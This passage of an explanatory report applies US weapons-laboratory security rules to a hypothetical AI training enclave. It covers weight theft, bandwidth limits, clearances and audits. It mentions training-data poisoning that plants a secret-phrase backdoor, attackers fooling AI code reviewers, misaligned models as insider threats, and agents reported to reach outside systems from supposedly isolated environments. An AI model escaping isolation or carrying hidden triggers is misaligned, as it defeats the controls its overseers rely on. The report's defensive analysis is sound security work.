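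The enclave gets a high confidentiality rating and a low availability rating, like the hypothetical cluster that simulated warheads. Its integrity rating is high rather than moderate because an attacker who tampers with training data could plant a behavior that appears only in response to a secret phrase, which ordinary tests might never use.

#### Accelerators and copies of the weights

The hardware inventory is the easiest requirement to meet. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to provide cryptographic proof of its identity and software, which would let the company check the inventory automatically. They also want to prevent the host server from accessing an accelerator's memory, even if an intruder has taken over the server.

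Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for instance, part of this protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. The company can't fix this itself, because a manufacturer must design such features into a chip years before delivery. The official has to accept the weakness, compensate for it with guards and locked racks, or refuse to authorize the cluster.

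Copies of the weights are harder to track. The cluster saves a checkpoint every two hours so that training can resume after a failure, which makes 1,080 checkpoints in 90 days. Each takes up 14 terabytes because it includes other numbers the training program needs in addition to the weights. Keeping them all would take about 15 petabytes, so the company keeps only the latest 20 and one from each of the 13 weeks. A program records each deletion.

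That still leaves up to 33 copies of the model at different stages, not counting backups or test versions. The inventory has to list each copy's location, its purpose and the people who can read it. Los Alamos had no such list of the classified files on its network in 2009, and the company would have the same problem if its inventory listed only machines.

#### Bringing in data and software

The company's training data comes from outside, mostly from the internet. A weapons laboratory imports software and patches but has far less reason to import billions of documents written by strangers. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a physically separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing suspicious items.

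If the screening program flags one in 1,000 of 10 billion documents, reviewers would have 10 million to read. At a minute each and 1,800 working hours a year, this would take one person about 93 years. The draft lets companies review a sample instead, which shows how well the program works. Most flagged documents go unread, and the company discards them.

The larger difficulty is the documents that the program doesn't flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defenses can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker from hiding harmful material in training data. The federal rules let an official accept such a risk but include no control that removes it.

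Software goes through the same staging area. A researcher who could install a new programming library from the internet in a minute might wait two days for it here, and the wait could be longer if the library needs four others. The company can reduce the delay by importing popular libraries in advance, but it shouldn't let researchers carry in software on flash drives to save time.

#### Letting results out but keeping weights in

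The best control in the draft relies on the sheer size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast anything can leave, so a thief who defeats every other safeguard still needs a long time to copy the model over the network. With a limit of 100 kilobits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take

(8 × 2 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁵ bits per second) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. The same limit lets out roughly 2,000 words of text per second, which is plenty for reports and test results.

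A limit of 100 kilobits per second is too low if the model does much of the research. Thiergart and colleagues describe a laboratory close to automating AI research as a main use case for Level 5. Suppose 5,000 AI agents, programs that use the model to carry out tasks, work in the research network and each receives 200 bytes of the model's output per second. Together they need 8 megabits per second, 80 times the limit. If the company raises the limit to match, a thief could copy the weights in 23 days, or in less than six if compression shrank them to a quarter of their size.

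One remedy in the draft is to remove the model's intermediate reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If that reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, the agents need only 0.8 megabits per second, and copying the uncompressed weights at that rate would take about 230 days. The company could also move some agents' work inside the enclave, or have the model send out brief plans for less capable models to carry out. Each option makes research a little more awkward, and the official has to decide how much delay to accept for the extra protection.

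The limit also stops the company from moving the model quickly between sites. Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which they admit may make training across several sites impractical.

If the company wants to sell access to the model, it must deliberately export the weights from the isolated system. Two people approve the export, a third checks that the encrypted drive holds only the approved version, and the inventory gains a new entry. The system that receives the weights needs its own authorization. A weapons laboratory has no comparable final step, because it never offers its designs to the public. Isolated training therefore gives the most protection to a model the company keeps for its own use, and much less to one that will soon run on hundreds of internet-connected servers.

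Exporting the weights from a laboratory's classified system would also require a classification review. If the weights contained Restricted Data, the laboratory couldn't move them to an ordinary commercial server.

#### Administrators and clearances

The company divides its 30 administrators into groups that run machines, manage accounts, hold encryption keys or review logs, and nobody belongs to more than one. Those who run machines can't alter the logs, and log reviewers can't enter the enclave. Under the draft, two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and one of them must be a weight custodian with the highest internal clearance.

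Separation of duties suits AI training as well as it suits weapon simulation, but it is expensive when a run stalls at night and a lone engineer has to wait for a colleague to wake up. If each accelerator costs $3 an hour, a stalled run on 20,000 accelerators wastes $60,000 an hour. The company needs two qualified people on call at all times, or somebody will eventually bypass the separation by creating an account with every privilege.

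The rules for physical access require even more people. The draft requires two people with the top clearance present in the secure area. If staff occupy it around the clock, they must cover 336 working hours a week, which takes at least ten people working 36 hours each. A repair technician without that clearance needs a continuous escort.

A private company would vet its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of clearance, with a disclosure form based on the government's and interviews for the top two levels. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. But it could use only sources legally open to private employers, and the draft leaves open whether this vetting is good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

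Federal clearances draw on better sources, but they are generally limited to US citizens. If 120 of the company's 400 researchers are foreign nationals, a cluster authorized for classified work would exclude them from the most important project. Clearances also didn't prevent the 2006 theft at Los Alamos, so the limits on copying and printing have to work even against people who have passed every check.

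#### Backups

Under the low availability rating, the company can tolerate an interruption, but it would still very much want to avoid losing the model. With one backup a week, a fire could destroy up to seven days of training. Repeating that training at $60,000 an hour would cost about $10 million, so the company decides to make a backup every day and store it in another secure building.

Every backup is a complete copy of the model on a drive that a person can carry. The company encrypts the drives, keeps the keys in a different building and requires two people to open a backup. It keeps only the latest three backups and practices restoring one each quarter. The federal rules work well for backups and barely slow research.

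#### Two thousand code changes a week

The warhead cluster had about 1,100 changes of every kind in a year. An AI company's researchers might make 2,000 changes to code in a week, and if the official spent half an hour on each, the job would take 25 full-time officials. Most of the decisions have to go to someone else:

| Type of change | Changes per week | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in confined parts of the research network | 1,700 | Nobody in advance, but programs enforce limits and keep logs |
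| Code that will run in the enclave | 280 | Another engineer, followed by automatic tests and a digital signature |
| Changes to accounts, logs or the outbound limit | 18 | The security officer |
| New connections, types of hardware or outside data sources | 2 | The authorizing official |

This division follows the draft's distinction between the enclave, where only tested and signed code may run, and the research network, where people and models can try things more freely. If each change to enclave code takes 45 minutes to review, 280 changes a week take 210 hours, the work of more than five full-time engineers.

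Researchers would probably complain most about losing interactive access. Many find errors by typing a command, looking at the result and trying another. Thiergart and colleagues forbid this in the enclave, so every attempt must go through testing and signing. If that takes two hours, a researcher gets four attempts in a working day instead of dozens.

A rule that sends only two changes a week to the official could also hide gradual change. In a year, engineers would make more than 14,000 changes to the enclave's code, perhaps replacing most of what the testers examined. Every quarter, the company therefore retests the controls that depend on this code.

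#### AI agents as users

DOE's rules for users fit AI agents badly. Under its order, every user has to log in with an identity card or a similar credential, acknowledge a warning that the government may monitor the system, and take annual training. An agent can't hold or lose a security clearance, and although it can click "OK" on the warning, the click would provide little information.

DOE's rule that every program must have only the privileges it needs is a better starting point. The company gives each agent its own account, which expires when the task ends, and names an employee who is responsible for it. The agent never gets more access than that employee has. If the agent shared the employee's account, investigators couldn't tell which of the two had opened a file.

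Separation of duties is harder to adapt. When two agents run on the same weights, a hidden behavior in the model affects both, yet a company could claim to satisfy the rule by having one write code and the other approve it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may write material specifically to fool AI code reviewers. For changes to the enclave, the company requires approval from a person who didn't assign the task.

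A security officer can't read all the logs that thousands of agents produce. If 5,000 agents each produce 1,000 log entries an hour, the officer receives 840 million entries a week. Another program has to read them, and the officer has to decide how far to trust that program. The draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as a type of insider threat, but this version has no controls specifically for it.

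#### The decision

The testers find that 36 of the enclave's 440 controls don't work. The company fixes 20, puts 12 in a corrective action plan, and asks the official to accept the other four, which include the gaps in the chips' memory protection and the unreliable screening of training data. The official grants authority for one year instead of the laboratories' usual three, provided that the outbound limit stays at 0.8 megabits per second.

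The year may still be too long. The authorization covers machines, software and connections, which could stay much the same while the company used them to train a far more capable model. Foreign governments would then have a stronger reason to steal the weights, and the model might be better at getting around the controls. DOE lets the official decide which changes need a new authorization, so the company writes its own rule that a model needs one before anyone uses it if it crosses one of the company's danger thresholds.

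### Who would inspect

The field office, Enterprise Assessments, the Inspector General and GAO could all examine a training cluster at a laboratory under their existing powers. The agency that authorized a company's classified cluster would inspect it. Outside scrutiny of a private cluster would come from state law or the company's promises.

| | DOE's Enterprise Assessments | Illinois audit | White House accord |
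|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspector | DOE | The developer | The company |
| What the inspector checks | Federal security requirements, partly through simulated attacks | Compliance with the act's requirements and the developer's own safety framework | Whether the company's controls work, with no common test method |
| Who gets the results | The government, while the public sees only titles | State officials and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
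| What happens after a bad result | The laboratory must plan repairs, and its authorizing official can restrict the system | The state attorney general can seek a penalty for some violations | The board committee is responsible for repairs |

#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The imaginary model would qualify if each accelerator averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second:

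20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶.

Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The auditor then checks whether the developer has followed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit doesn't judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The center considers this approach modest but defensible because experts still disagree about how to measure AI safety. It also wants developers to make their published frameworks concrete.

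A weapons laboratory has less freedom than an AI company to set its own standard, because it must justify each departure from the federal baseline to a federal official. If an AI company promised only "appropriate" protection for its weights, an auditor would find it hard to show that the company had fallen short. The auditor could test specific commitments if the company published them, such as its limit on outbound data and the number of people who could open a backup.

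The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year, whereas Enterprise Assessments doesn't risk losing a laboratory as a customer.

Isolation shouldn't prevent an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but lets the developer insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies. Inspectors work in a similar way at a laboratory, but the right to read materials doesn't clearly include a right to test the cluster by attacking it, as GAO did at Los Alamos.

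The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the imaginary company's model, the company might therefore not have to report it, even though the theft could cause harm later. DOE's sites, by contrast, must report any cybersecurity incident that involves a national security system.

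The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The public may still learn more from these audits than from DOE's inspections of classified networks, because the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

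#### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should keep models from breaking into other systems, which also matters for isolated training.

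The accord would give the imaginary company most of the structure it needs, including the committee that its authorizing official reports to. But it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are supposed to develop standards together. Unless those standards are specific, two companies could both claim to comply even if one's outside evaluator spent months attacking its cluster and the other's spent a week reading policies.

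Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the question is fair. The president described the approach as corporate "self-policing," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, so the arrangements could change before the first Illinois audits.

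In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed his company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could see the everyday shortcuts that an annual auditor would probably miss. The nearest equivalent at a laboratory is the field office, which at Los Alamos in 2006 had too few people to visit the rooms. Much will therefore depend on how many evaluators there are, whether they have accounts on the isolated cluster, and how free they are to tell someone outside the company what they find.

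They should also test the isolation with the model itself. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents under test that year had reached outside systems from environments that people had thought were isolated. The imaginary company could give its evaluators a copy of the model inside the enclave and let them instruct it to get a harmless marked file out, much as Enterprise Assessments has its testers act as malicious employees.

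An evaluator with this much access could also steal the weights. The company would have to vet evaluators as thoroughly as it vets its own administrators and apply the two-person rule to them. If the company controlled their pay or could remove them at will, they would have little more independence than its own staff.
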